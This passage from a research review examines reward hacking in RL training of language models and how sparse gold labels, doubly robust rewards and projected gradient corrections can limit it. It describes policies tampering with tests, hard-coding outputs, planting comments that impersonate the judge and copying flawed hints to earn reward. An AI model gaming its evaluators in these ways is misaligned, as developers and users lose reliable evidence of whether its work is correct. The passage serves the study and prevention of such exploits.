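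These rates are lower bounds if the panel is right, because a criterion doesn't count if even one panel model credits it. But they don't measure how much exploitation has built up. An exploit that the judge credits at every checkpoint counts only the first time, while a borderline criterion that the judge drops and credits again counts twice. Borderline criteria probably also explain part of the 15 to 28 per cent under the stronger judge, which wrongly credited only about 5 per cent of all criteria before training. The upward trend under the weaker judge is better evidence of exploitation than the level of the rates.

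Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to whole answers. Their policies see an image and a request, and must answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classifies each answer as reward hacking or not, for example when it refuses a harmless request. Their newly rewarded failure rate is the share of hacking among the answers that earn a higher reward than the answer given before RL:

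NRFR = P(hacking | reward after RL > reward before RL)

The baseline for the newly rewarded failure rate is the share of hacks among all answers. On clear-cut requests, this overall share for the smallest policy was 42.6 per cent under a reward based mainly on whether the policy refused, and 25.5 per cent under a reward also based on how the answer compared with a reference. For the largest policy, the shares were 18.3 and 11.9 per cent. The newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall share in all four cases, so answers that gained reward were hacks more often than the rest.

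Yao and colleagues conclude that RL created new failures. The measure alone can't establish this, because it does not account for whether the answer before RL was already a hack. An experimenter with an exact verifier can fix this by counting only the prompts where the earlier answer was not a hack.

### Gold accuracy on new prompts

All of these measures can improve while the policy gets no better at the task, so the experimenter also needs to judge the policy by the gold standard on held-out prompts, which it never trained on. In the computer-use experiments, the policy trained directly on the gold rules passed 56.2 per cent of its training attempts, compared with 48.9 per cent for the policy trained on SeekJudge. On held-out tasks, the gold-trained policy passed 30.2 per cent and the SeekJudge policy 31.6 per cent. With only 12 to 24 tasks of each kind, success on the training tasks was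 a poor guide to general skill.

Held-out accuracy can miss exploitation completely. In the LeetCode runs, it was about the same whether half of the held-out answers were exploits or almost none were. This can happen when a policy cheats only on problems it can't solve, because those answers would have been wrong anyway.

An average can also hide losses on individual prompts. When Yao and colleagues trained their largest policy with their better reward, the average quality score rose by 0.22 on a ten-point scale, but 26.4 per cent of answers were worse than before RL.

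The gold standard may also miss the same flaws as the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong models preferred the trained policy when grading with the rubric, but the original model when grading without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content. If the gold standard is a stronger model using the same rubric as the judge, it helps to grade some answers without the rubric.

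### The comparison runs

A test of sparse gold labels needs at least the first three of these runs. The other two show where an improvement comes from.

| Run | What training receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | No gold labels | How much does the policy exploit the judge? |
| Full | A gold label on every output that could need one | How much exploitation remains when labels are unlimited? |
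| Sparse | Judge scores, and gold labels within the budget | How much do a few labels help? |
| Labelled only | Only the outputs with gold labels | Do the judge's scores add anything? |
| Labels first | The same number of labels, all spent before RL | Do the labels have to come during training? |

All runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts in the same order. Li and colleagues do this by giving the runs in a comparison the same random seed, so they can compare the runs prompt by prompt.

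The labelled-only run matters because the judge's scores may do more harm than good. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with the policy's own majority vote as the judge. They rewarded an answer if it matched the most common answer in its group, except on 20 per cent of the prompts, where it had to match the true answer. Policies trained on these prompts alone did better than policies that also trained on the majority votes for the other 80 per cent. This held whether they chose the 20 per cent at random or in any of three other ways. So if a sparse run beats the judge-only run, that doesn't prove the judge is useful. The votes did help in the paper's own method, CARE, which trains classifiers to predict which votes are reliable and keeps only those.

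The labelled-only run is harder to set up in most audit designs, because an expert's verdict usually applies to a single output, whereas one true answer to a mathematics problem lets a program score the whole group. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it can't learn from a group with only one labelled answer. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being labelled, only about 6 per cent of groups of eight contain two or more labels. The experimenter therefore has to label whole groups in this run, or compare each verdict with an average from other prompts.

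For the labels-first run, the experimenter draws outputs from the starting policy, collects the same number of gold labels and uses them to improve the judge. These outputs may contain few of the exploits that appear later, which is the main reason to expect labels during training to work better. Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 gold labels in this way, to fit the formula that turns SeekJudge's partial scores into a reward. On the presentation tasks, a policy trained with this formula passed 38.8 per cent of held-out attempts, compared with 36.5 per cent for a policy trained with a formula fitted on other benchmarks. That difference is about as large as the usual variation between runs. They did not try using the 1,000 labels during RL.

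### The share of the damage prevented

Three of the runs can be combined into one number:

share prevented = (none − sparse) / (none − full)

Here "none" is the result of the judge-only run. If the exploit rates are 50 per cent without gold labels, 20 per cent with sparse labels and 2 per cent with full labels, the share prevented is 30/48, or 62.5 per cent.

The formula also works for accuracy, since the numerator and the denominator both change sign. In the majority-vote experiments, the four-billion-parameter policy averaged 32.03 per cent on six mathematics tests when trained without true answers and 41.14 per cent when trained with true answers for every prompt. With true answers for a random 20 per cent of prompts, it averaged 32.15 per cent, recovering about 1 per cent of the loss. For the largest policy the result was −13 per cent, because it scored slightly lower with those labels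 than with none. CARE, also with true answers for 20 per cent of prompts, recovered 55 per cent of the loss for the four-billion-parameter policy and 88 per cent for the largest. It also discards prompts whose votes it classifies as unreliable, so the labels alone don't account for the improvement.

The share prevented is meaningful only if the full run shows the most that gold labels can achieve, so the full run should give a caught exploit the same reward as the sparse run does. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a sparse run with a harsh penalty ended with fewer exploits than a full run with a mild one, which would put the share above 100 per cent. On the held-out computer tasks, the policy trained on SeekJudge's scores did better than the one trained on gold verdicts, so there was no loss for labels to recover and the formula would be meaningless.

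A policy can also get a high share without learning anything useful. One that collapses into gibberish has an exploit rate of 0 and would score 50/48, or 104 per cent, in the worked case. The simplest protection is to report the rates of correct answers, exploits and ordinary failures together for every run. The report should also include answer length, because Li and colleagues found that their preset measures missed a drift toward longer answers, some of which hit the length limit before they were finished.

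### Counting the labels

A figure of "20 per cent" can describe very different amounts of work. Suppose a training step has 32 prompts with eight answers each, and the judge accepts half of the 256 answers.

| 20 per cent of | Verdicts or answers to buy per step |
|---|---|
| All outputs | About 51 verdicts |
| Accepted outputs | About 26 verdicts |
| Prompts, with one true answer each | About 6 true answers |

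A program can score 48 outputs using the six true answers, whereas an expert would have to read and judge each output.

A label budget set as a percentage of accepted outputs also changes during training. When a method suppresses exploits, the judge accepts fewer outputs, so the method uses fewer labels. Two of Li and colleagues' methods had the same percentage budget, but one used about half as many labels as the other. Comparisons should therefore include the total number of gold labels for each run, counting those used before RL or to choose settings.

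Fixing the final step in advance prevents the experimenter from using hidden labels to choose when to stop. Wang and colleagues instead define the goal of the majority-vote experiments as the performance of the best checkpoint from all of training, which also ignores any later collapse. A coding mistake can also leak measurement labels into training. This is easy to test for, because with a label budget of zero the sparse run should reproduce the judge-only run, apart from small numerical differences.

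### How many outputs, seeds and steps

The usual 95 per cent interval for an exploit rate p, measured on n outputs, is about ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At an exploit rate of 5 per cent, that is ±3.0 percentage points for 200 outputs and ±1.35 for 1,000. An experimenter could therefore reliably distinguish 5 per cent from 2 per cent with 1,000 outputs from each run, but not with 200. If 200 outputs contain no exploits, the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent.

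The formula assumes independent outputs, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.5, then 1,000 outputs, with eight answers to each of 125 prompts, give only as much information as about 220 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±2.9 points. Using more prompts with fewer answers per prompt would give a more precise estimate for the same number of gold verdicts.

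Errors in any of the three rates carry over into the share prevented. With 1,000 independent outputs per run, the 62.5 per cent in the worked case is uncertain by about ±6 points. If the three rates were 8, 5 and 2 per cent, the share would be 50 per cent, with an uncertainty of about ±27 points. A judge that the policy hardly exploits is therefore a poor test, even with many outputs.

These intervals do not cover the variation between training runs. Li and colleagues ran one set-up, a full check with a mild penalty, on three seeds and found late exploit rates of 21.1, 1.4 and 8.4 per cent. An experimenter with only the second seed would have reported a near-complete success. The average is 10.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about ±25 points, so even three seeds are too few for a precise estimate when results vary this much. Sampling more outputs from each run would not narrow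 that interval.

A short run may end before exploitation begins. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues did a separate training run for each combination of four features and two datasets. They defined the start of hacking as the step where the score gap and the feature's share of high-scoring answers had both passed a threshold. Hacking began at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478 in six of the runs and never began in the other two. A 100-step experiment would have shown hacking in only two of the eight. The measured start also depends on the thresholds, and changing them moved it between steps 301 and 443 for one feature.

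Starting from a checkpoint where the policy already exploits the judge avoids the wait for exploitation to appear, but the run still has to be long enough to show whether exploitation returns after it falls. In one of Li and colleagues' runs with few labels and a very harsh penalty, the exploit rate fell to 2.0 per cent by about step 18 but had risen to 10.2 per cent by step 40. When they continued the run with a fresh optimizer, it reached 44.9 per cent within ten more steps.

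## What gold labels add to training on the judge's scores alone

Gold labels are expensive, so a developer will first look for a cheaper method. Several methods try to limit exploitation using only the judge, the starting policy or some extra models. They have had successes, but each depends on an assumption that the developer cannot confirm from the judge's scores.

### Methods that use no gold labels during RL

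A *KL penalty* lowers an answer's reward according to how much more likely the trained policy makes it than the starting policy did. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave no higher gold score than stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it also widened the gap between the judge's score and the gold score. They left the penalty out of their other RL runs, but warned that the result might depend heavily on the training settings.

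A year later, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao's design with five judges instead of one. They trained all five on the same comparisons and varied only the random seed. In some runs, they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. They combined the five scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest or by taking the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four judges give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth, which the policy has learned to exploit, gives it 6. The average is 2, but the lowest score is 1 and the average minus half the variance is 0, so neither rule rewards the exploit.

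Both cautious rules eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500. In RL with PPO, they reduced it, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without visibly lowering the final gold score. With a single judge, the penalty alone needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and it noticeably lowered the final gold score.

These are early results with small models, and newer figures are less encouraging. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on programming tasks where the policy can write the expected outputs into its code or tamper with the tests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4 judging which answers gamed the tests.

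| Training | Answers that game the tests (%) | Problems solved at the first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| PPO with an ensemble of judges | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| PPO with a trained exploit detector | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The KL penalty and the ensemble each removed less than a third of the increase in gaming. But this ensemble averaged its judges' scores, which Coste and colleagues had already found to be the weakest way to combine scores when some labels were wrong. The detector is Beigi and colleagues' own method. They train one policy to look for exploits and a classifier to recognize them from the reward model's internal activations, then reduce the reward for suspicious answers. They checked the classifier's examples of genuine answers against the ground truth, so the method uses gold labels before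 the final RL run.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a mathematical reason for staying close to the starting policy, which they call the base policy. They assume that the judge's score and the true reward have a correlation of r on the base policy's answers. Their theorem then guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (judge gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

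Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy. χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (new probability / old probability) − 1 over the trained policy's answers. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a judge gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. But if training makes a policy always give an answer it used to give 1% of the time, χ² is 99. With r still at 0.8, the judge's score would have to rise by about 6 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any true gain. The same change has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats, so a chi-squared penalty discourages such extreme changes more strongly than a KL penalty does.

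In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty gave 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. Both penalties prevented the collapse, but neither raised the score far above where it started, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. They report each penalty at the weight that gave the highest true reward. A developer would need gold labels to find that weight and to measure r.

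The most recent alternative is debate, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). One model solves a mathematics problem as the generator, then argues as the critic that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The experiment used known answers only to measure accuracy.

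Without the critic, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained them, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With the critic, accuracy peaked later and then held. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 per cent with it and 77.3 per cent with an exact verifier as the reward, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap to the verifier. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without gold labels cannot tell when to stop training.

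Some of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. The critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, and limits of up to 150 words were needed to prevent this. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic misled the judge with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse, although accuracy rose.

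### When the exploit share grows

Moya and colleagues ask what any method can achieve when its only information about correctness comes from the judge. They divide the policy's answers into correct answers, exploits and rejected answers. They assume the judge accepts every correct answer, so all rejected answers are wrong. If p_G is the probability of a correct answer and p_H the exploit rate, the judge accepts a share p = p_G + p_H of all answers. The *exploit share*, q = p_H / p, is the share of accepted answers that are exploits.

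Training on the judge's verdicts raises p, but correct answers can still become rarer if the share of exploits among accepted answers grows enough. Suppose acceptance rises from 60 to 70 per cent while that share rises from 30 to 45 per cent. Correct answers then fall from 42 to 38.5 per cent of all answers, and exploits rise from 18 to 31.5 per cent.

To find out when the exploit share grows, Moya and colleagues treat training as a continuous movement of the policy's parameters along the exact gradient of p, the direction in which acceptance rises fastest. For each population they also calculate the gradient of its log-probability, written s_G for correct answers, s_H for exploits and s_N for rejected answers. The exploit share grows exactly when

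(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term with q, which Moya and colleagues call *hack bias*, is never negative. Exploits contribute to the gradient of p in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so a larger share strengthens the push toward more exploits. The other term, *leakage*, is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. For example, if the judge rejects mostly untidy answers and exploits tend to be even tidier than correct answers, then exploits gain more than correct answers as the policy learns to write tidily. If exploits are less tidy than correct answers, leakage is negative and works against exploits.

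Moya and colleagues show how the two terms interact in a small simulation. The policy chooses among 48 fixed answers to each of eight prompts, and each answer has four numerical features. At the start the leakage is −1 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 4, so the exploit share grows if 4q − 1 > 0, or when q is above 25 per cent. They started runs with q at 10, 30 and 50 per cent. Correctness improved along with acceptance when q started at 10 per cent, improved and then declined when it started at 30 per cent, and declined throughout when it started at 50 per cent.

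They then kept the starting share at 30 per cent and changed only the features of the rejected answers. Correctness rose throughout when leakage was −3, but began to fall after a brief rise when leakage was +1. The starting exploit share alone therefore does not determine the outcome, much as the judge's initial error rate did not predict collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. A developer also cannot check the condition during training from the judge's verdicts, because calculating s_G and s_H requires knowing which accepted answers are correct.

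### Why the judge's verdicts are not enough

In the impossibility proof, a policy gives two types of answer, A and B, and the judge accepts both. The proof compares the case where A is correct and B is an exploit with the case where B is correct and A is an exploit.

If we run the same training under each truth, with the same starting policy, judge and random numbers, then at the first step the policy samples the same answers, the judge gives them the same rewards, and the parameters change in the same way. Each later step therefore also begins with the same policy in both runs, so the two training records are identical throughout, including every answer, reward, probability and gradient.

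Any method that adjusts the updates using only this record also makes the same adjustments in both runs. To guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers, it would have to make B but not A less likely under the first truth, and A but not B less likely under the second. No update does both, so no such method can give this guarantee. More verdicts from the same judge would not help, because they would be the same under both truths.

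The argument also applies to detecting exploitation. The training record would look the same if A and B were both correct, so a detector based on it would flag exploitation equally often whether or not there are exploits. Even if one of the rival methods works, its own training record cannot in general confirm that it worked.

Moya and colleagues calculate that the KL penalty still keeps the exploit rate within √(KL/2) of its starting value. This limit is 20 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. At 2 nats it is 100 points, which is no limit, and some of the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues passed a KL divergence of 150 by their measure. Even a tight limit restricts only how much the exploit rate changes, so if the starting policy already produces many exploits, staying close to it preserves them.

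The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible truth. A method without gold labels may still work, because outside knowledge can exclude some of these truths. In Countdown-Code, for example, anyone who knows the rules of the game can forbid edits to the target, even though the judge rewards them. This knowledge comes from the task description, so it requires no gold label.

The rival methods rely on outside assumptions of this sort. An ensemble helps if its judges make different mistakes, but not with a mistake they all share. Laidlaw and colleagues assume a known correlation on the base policy's answers, and debate works if a critic can expose errors more easily than it can invent them. The theorem assumes a fixed judge, so it only partly covers debate, where the critic's arguments change the verdicts during training. A rival method may be enough if its assumption is right.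 Gold labels add evidence about which accepted answers are correct, which can be used to test that assumption.

### The projected correction

Moya and colleagues use this evidence to change the direction of the policy's update. Let g be the gradient of acceptance and h the gradient of the exploit rate. Ordinary training moves the parameters along g. The obvious correction, subtracting a multiple of h, makes exploits less likely but can also make correct answers less likely, because the same parameters affect both.

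An example with two parameters shows the problem. Suppose the gradient for correct answers is (2, −1) and the gradient for exploits is h = (2, 1), so their sum is g = (4, 0). Moving along −h changes the exploit rate by −5 per unit and the correct rate by −3. Most of this movement reverses g, the direction that makes the judge accept more answers of either type.

The *projected correction* removes the part of h that points along g:

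h⊥ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g

Here h⊥ is (0, 1). Moving along −h⊥ lowers the exploit rate by 1 and raises the correct rate by 1. The two changes always cancel because h⊥ is at right angles to g, so a small correction step moves probability from exploits to correct answers and leaves total acceptance unchanged.

The full update is g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. In the example, g alone raises both rates by 8. With λ = 2, the exploit rate rises by 6 and the correct rate by 10. If the two populations were equally common before the update, the exploit share falls even though exploits become more frequent. The exploit rate falls only if λ exceeds 8.

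To limit the exploit share over a whole run, Moya and colleagues start from its rate of change under the corrected update:

dq/dt = q(1 − q)b − λ‖h⊥‖²/p

The term b = (s_H − s_G) · g is the pressure toward exploits from the judge's reward. They assume that b never exceeds some number D and that ‖h⊥‖²/p never falls below κq, so that the correction keeps enough strength throughout. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, it follows that

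dq/dt ≤ D/4 − λκq

Solving this gives the bound:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

The initial exploit share decays at rate λκ, while continuing pressure from the judge adds an amount that approaches D/(4λκ). Suppose the starting share is 0.3, D = 0.2 and t = 5. If λκ = 1, the initial share contributes 0.002 and the pressure contributes 0.050, so the exploit share is at most about 0.05. If λκ = 0.1, the contributions are 0.182 and 0.197, and the upper bound is 0.38. This bound is higher than the starting share, so it no longer shows that the correction helps, although the correction may still help.

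A developer could not use this formula to choose a label budget, because calculating D and κ requires knowing all the exploits. In the simulation, Moya and colleagues estimated both after the run. The theorem also assumes that the labels cover every exploit the policy might produce during training. If the judge rejects some correct answers, total correctness can fall even while exploits become rarer.

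The correction still works with incomplete coverage if the labelled exploits point in roughly the same direction as the others. Moya and colleagues labelled a fixed subset of answers in a version of the simulation with a small neural network. The final exploit rate stayed high when the subset was small and fell to nearly zero as the subset grew. Random checks avoid permanent blind spots because every accepted answer has some chance of being labelled. Dividing each caught exploit's contribution by its probability of being checked makes the estimate of h correct on average, but with only a few labels the estimate can still be poor on any single step.

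### A test with a small language model

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing them, such as 1 → 12 and 2 → 21. With this rule, 121122 becomes 122112122121. All 12 digits must be right for the answer to be correct, but the judge checks only the last two. Each prompt also includes a hint whose last two digits are right but which has at least one mistake before them, so copying it produces an exploit.

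Before RL, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on a mix of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers, so it did not have to discover this exploit during RL. They then trained it for 20 rounds of 16 answers, 320 in all, and repeated each run with five seeds. The table gives average results on separate test prompts.

| Training | Correct (%) | Exploits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 30.5 | 39.1 |
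| GRPO on the judge's verdicts | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| With projected correction, all accepted answers checked | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| With projected correction, half checked | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| With projected correction, a quarter checked | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| With unprojected correction, all checked | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| With unprojected correction, half checked | 97.2 | 1.9 |
| With unprojected correction, a quarter checked | 96.1 | 3.4 |

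Without checks, the judge accepted 99.4 per cent of the final policy's answers, although almost all of them were wrong. Checking a quarter of accepted answers prevented about 97 per cent as much exploitation as checking all of them. Correctness under the two differed by about as much as it usually varies between seeds (97.2 against 95.2 per cent). A second starting mixture, with fewer rejected answers, gave results similar to those from the first, both with and without full checking.

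Checking a quarter of accepted answers took 72 gold labels per run, compared with 293 under full checking. Those 72 labels are few, but they covered more than a fifth of all the answers in the run. The experiment did not test smaller budgets such as 5 per cent, which would have provided less than one label per round.

The scaling of the correction probably helped the sparse runs. The researchers made the correction at least as long as the ordinary GRPO step, no matter how many exploits the checks had found. A single caught exploit could therefore move the policy as far as several could, though in a less reliable direction. The correction could also update the policy in rounds where the judge's equal rewards left every advantage at zero.

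The task made a good direction easy to find. All the planted exploits came from copying a hint, so a label penalizing one also discouraged the others, as with the seeded "{". The policy had also learned the correct method before RL, so training only had to make it use that method more often. A policy that cheats because it cannot solve the problem would have no correct method to switch to. None of the runs included a KL penalty, an ensemble or debate, so the experiment does not show whether gold labels would work better than these methods on the same task.

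Unlike the theorem, the experiment did not require labels on every exploit, so it gives some evidence that random partial checks can be enough. The proof does not show how few checks would be enough.

The projection mattered less than the labels. With full checking, the projected correction was ahead after five rounds, at 85.0 per cent correct compared with 65.6 per cent for the unprojected one, but the unprojected correction finished slightly higher at every label budget. Apart from its scaling, the unprojected correction only lowers the reward of each caught exploit, so in this test a developer could have got nearly all of the benefit by changing only the rewards.

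## Correcting the reward with a random sample of gold labels

If an expert checks a random 5 per cent of answers and training sets the reward for each caught exploit to 0, exploits still earn 0.95 on average. Because the checks are random, each caught exploit represents about 20 exploits, including itself. Training can therefore multiply the correction by 20 to account for the 19 that the expert didn't check.

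### The doubly robust reward

For a given output, let J be the judge's score and G the gold label. The experimenter checks the output with probability p, and m is 1 if the check takes place and 0 otherwise. The *doubly robust reward* is

R = J + (m/p)(G − J)

An unchecked output keeps the judge's score. A checked output receives that score plus the correction G − J, divided by p.

On average, this reward equals the gold label. Once the policy has written the output, J and G are fixed, and only m is random. Since m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average of m/p is p/p = 1. Therefore

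average of R = J + 1 × (G − J) = G

The proof makes no assumption about the judge. Even a judge that accepts everything leaves the average at G.

An exploit has J = 1 and G = 0. With p = 0.05, it receives 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19 if the expert checks it and 1 otherwise. Its mean reward is 0.05 × (−19) + 0.95 × 1 = 0, the same as for an ordinary failure. A correct answer receives 1 whether or not the expert checks it, because J and G are both 1.

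The proof requires p to be known and positive. It can vary between outputs if the experimenter records it each time, but given p, the decision to check must not depend on the gold label. An output with no chance of being checked keeps any error the judge made. In Countdown-Code this is harmless for rejected answers, which are always wrong, so the experimenter can check only accepted ones. If the judge accepts half the outputs, the same number of labels then covers 10 per cent of accepted answers instead of 5, and a caught exploit receives a reward of −9 instead of −19.

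The result for rewards also holds for the policy's update. Each answer contributes its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, and if the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, it is a linear function of the rewards. Li and colleagues prove that the correction is then *unbiased*, meaning that the average update on a given batch is the same as if the expert had checked every accepted answer.

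### Origins in advertising and surveys

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) used this formula to evaluate rules for decisions such as which advertisement to show a website visitor. The site can record whether the visitor clicks on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on another one.

One solution is to train a model to predict the missing clicks, which gives biased results if the model is wrong. Another is to use only the observed clicks and divide each by the probability of showing that advertisement, which is right on average but noisy. Dudík and colleagues combined the two by starting from the prediction and, wherever they had an observation, adding the observed value minus the prediction, divided by the probability. They credit this form to a 1976 paper by Cassel and colleagues and were the first to study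 it for learning policies. In a gold-label experiment, the judge's score replaces the prediction and the gold label replaces the observed click.

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Dudík and colleagues show that its bias is the average of Δ × δ, where

- Δ = J − G, the judge's error
- δ = 1 − (actual checking probability / assumed checking probability)

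An experimenter who chooses the checks with a random number generator knows the probability of each check, so δ is 0 and the judge's errors cause no bias. But the formula has to use the probability that an answer actually gets a label. If the experimenter requests checks on 5 per cent of answers and a fifth of the requests time out at random, only 4 per cent get a label. If the formula still divides by 0.05, δ is 0.2 and an exploit earns 0.04 × (−19) + 0.96 × 1 = 0.2 on average instead of 0.

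Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine classification datasets, revealing the outcome of only one randomly chosen answer per example. A simple prediction model on its own gave badly biased estimates of a classifier's error rate. Both methods that divide by the probability of choosing the revealed answer were unbiased, and the doubly robust one was less noisy.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to training on human preferences, but to solve a different problem. Its method trains on a fixed set of comparisons between pairs of answers and tolerates an error in either the model of people's preferences or the estimate of the policy that wrote the answers. It does not use random checks to catch exploits that appear during training.

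### Noise and rare exploits

An average of 0 can hide very large swings. For a given output, the variance of the doubly robust reward is

variance of R = ((1 − p)/p) × (G − J)²

For an exploit checked with probability 0.05, the variance is 0.95/0.05 = 19, a standard deviation of about 4.4 on a reward that normally runs from 0 to 1. At p = 0.28 the variance is 2.6, and at p = 0.5 it is 1. Outputs that the judge scores correctly add no noise at any p, which is the main advantage of starting from the judge's score.

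The noise matters most when exploits are rare. In the table, each training step has 256 outputs, as in both of Li and colleagues' environments, and 5 per cent of them are checked.

| | 1 per cent exploits | 25 per cent exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits per step | 2.6 | 64 |
| Exploits caught | About one every eight steps | About three per step |
| Steps in which the checks catch none | 88 per cent | 4 per cent |
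| Steps until the average reward of all exploits so far has a standard deviation of 0.1 | About 740 | About 30 |

The last row follows from the variance of 19. An average over 1,900 exploits has a variance of 19/1,900 = 0.01, so its standard deviation is 0.1. At 2.6 exploits per step, it takes about 740 steps to produce 1,900 exploits. A run of 40 steps at this rate would contain about 100 exploits, and the checks would catch about five of them.

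When exploits are rare, therefore, the judge alone determines how training treats them in most steps. Training reinforces two or three exploits per step for about eight steps, then penalizes one exploit by 19. These effects would cancel out if the policy stayed the same in between, but each reinforcing step makes exploits a little more likely. As exploits become more common, the checks catch more of them and the correction becomes steadier. The correction is therefore weakest when exploitation starts, though there is also the least to correct then.

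Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks any update whose gradient exceeds a set size, can also upset the balance. It is most likely to affect the steps that contain a large penalty. Suppose a batch contains one exploit, and clipping halves the update only when the expert catches it. The exploit's effective average reward is then 0.05 × (−9.5) + 0.95 × 1 = 0.475, about halfway between the unclipped average of 0 and the judge's reward of 1. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW also transform the gradient nonlinearly, because they scale each update by the size of recent gradients. Li and colleagues note that, because of clipping and adaptive optimizers, the proof covers the average gradient but not the average change in the policy's parameters.

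### Giving the judge less weight

Because all the noise comes from the judge's errors, relying on the judge less can reduce it. Let w be the weight on the judge's score:

R = wJ + (m/p)(G − wJ)

The reward still averages to G for any fixed w, because the wJ terms cancel. Setting w = 1 gives the doubly robust reward, and setting w = 0 trains on the gold labels alone. The noise added is proportional to w² for an exploit and to (1 − w)² for a correct answer.

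If the judge errs only by accepting exploits, the average variance per output is smallest when the weight w is 1 − q, where the exploit share q is the fraction of accepted answers that are exploits. This weight is the probability that an accepted answer is correct. The next table gives the average variance per output when the judge accepts half of the outputs and the expert checks 5 per cent.

| Exploit share | Full weight on the judge (w = 1) | Labels alone (w = 0) | Best weight (w = 1 − q) |
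|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.95 | 8.55 | 0.86 |
| 30 per cent | 2.85 | 6.65 | 2.00 |
| 90 per cent | 8.55 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Giving the judge's scores full weight is nearly ideal while exploits are a small minority. Once the policy mostly exploits the judge, those scores add far more noise than they remove, and training on the gold labels alone would be much steadier.

Statisticians call a quantity that serves this purpose a *control variate*. It is cheap to measure and correlated with the expensive quantity of interest. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, used one to train simulated robots. They had an accurate but expensive simulator and a crude but cheap one. They ran a few trials in the accurate simulator, then repeated each in the cheap simulator from the same starting position and with the same random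 numbers behind the robot's actions, so that the two results would be correlated. Many further cheap trials gave them the cheap simulator's average. Their estimate is

Z = X + c(Y − μ)

where X is the accurate result, Y the matching cheap result and μ the average cheap result. Since Y − μ averages 0, any fixed c leaves the average of Z equal to that of X. The best c reduces the variance by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y.

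In a gold-label experiment, X is the gold verdict on a checked output, Y is the judge's score on the same output, and c = −w. If the judge accepts half of the outputs and 30 per cent of those are exploits, ρ² is 0.54. Combining the judge's scores with the labels then gives an estimate of the policy's average gold score with 54 per cent less variance than the labels alone. If 90 per cent of accepted outputs are exploits, ρ² is 0.05 and the judge's scores barely improve the estimate.

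The robot experiments suggest that a bad control variate does not necessarily ruin training. In one test, the low-fidelity simulator's reward was the negative of the true reward, and the method could still work because a consistently reversed reward is as informative as a correct one. An exploited judge is a harder case because it scores some answers correctly and others incorrectly, and the proportion changes as the policy learns. That work also did not test the method on language models.

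### Why estimated weights can hurt

The best weight is unknown, so the experimenter has to estimate it from gold labels. Eyre and Madras (2025), in *Regression for the Mean*, studied what happens when these are scarce. They wanted to measure how often language models refuse a request, using a few human labels and a large number of automatic ones. The standard method for combining the two chooses the weight as

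w = covariance of human and automatic labels / variance of automatic labels

This is the slope from an ordinary linear regression. When the judge's only errors are exploits, it also equals 1 − q.

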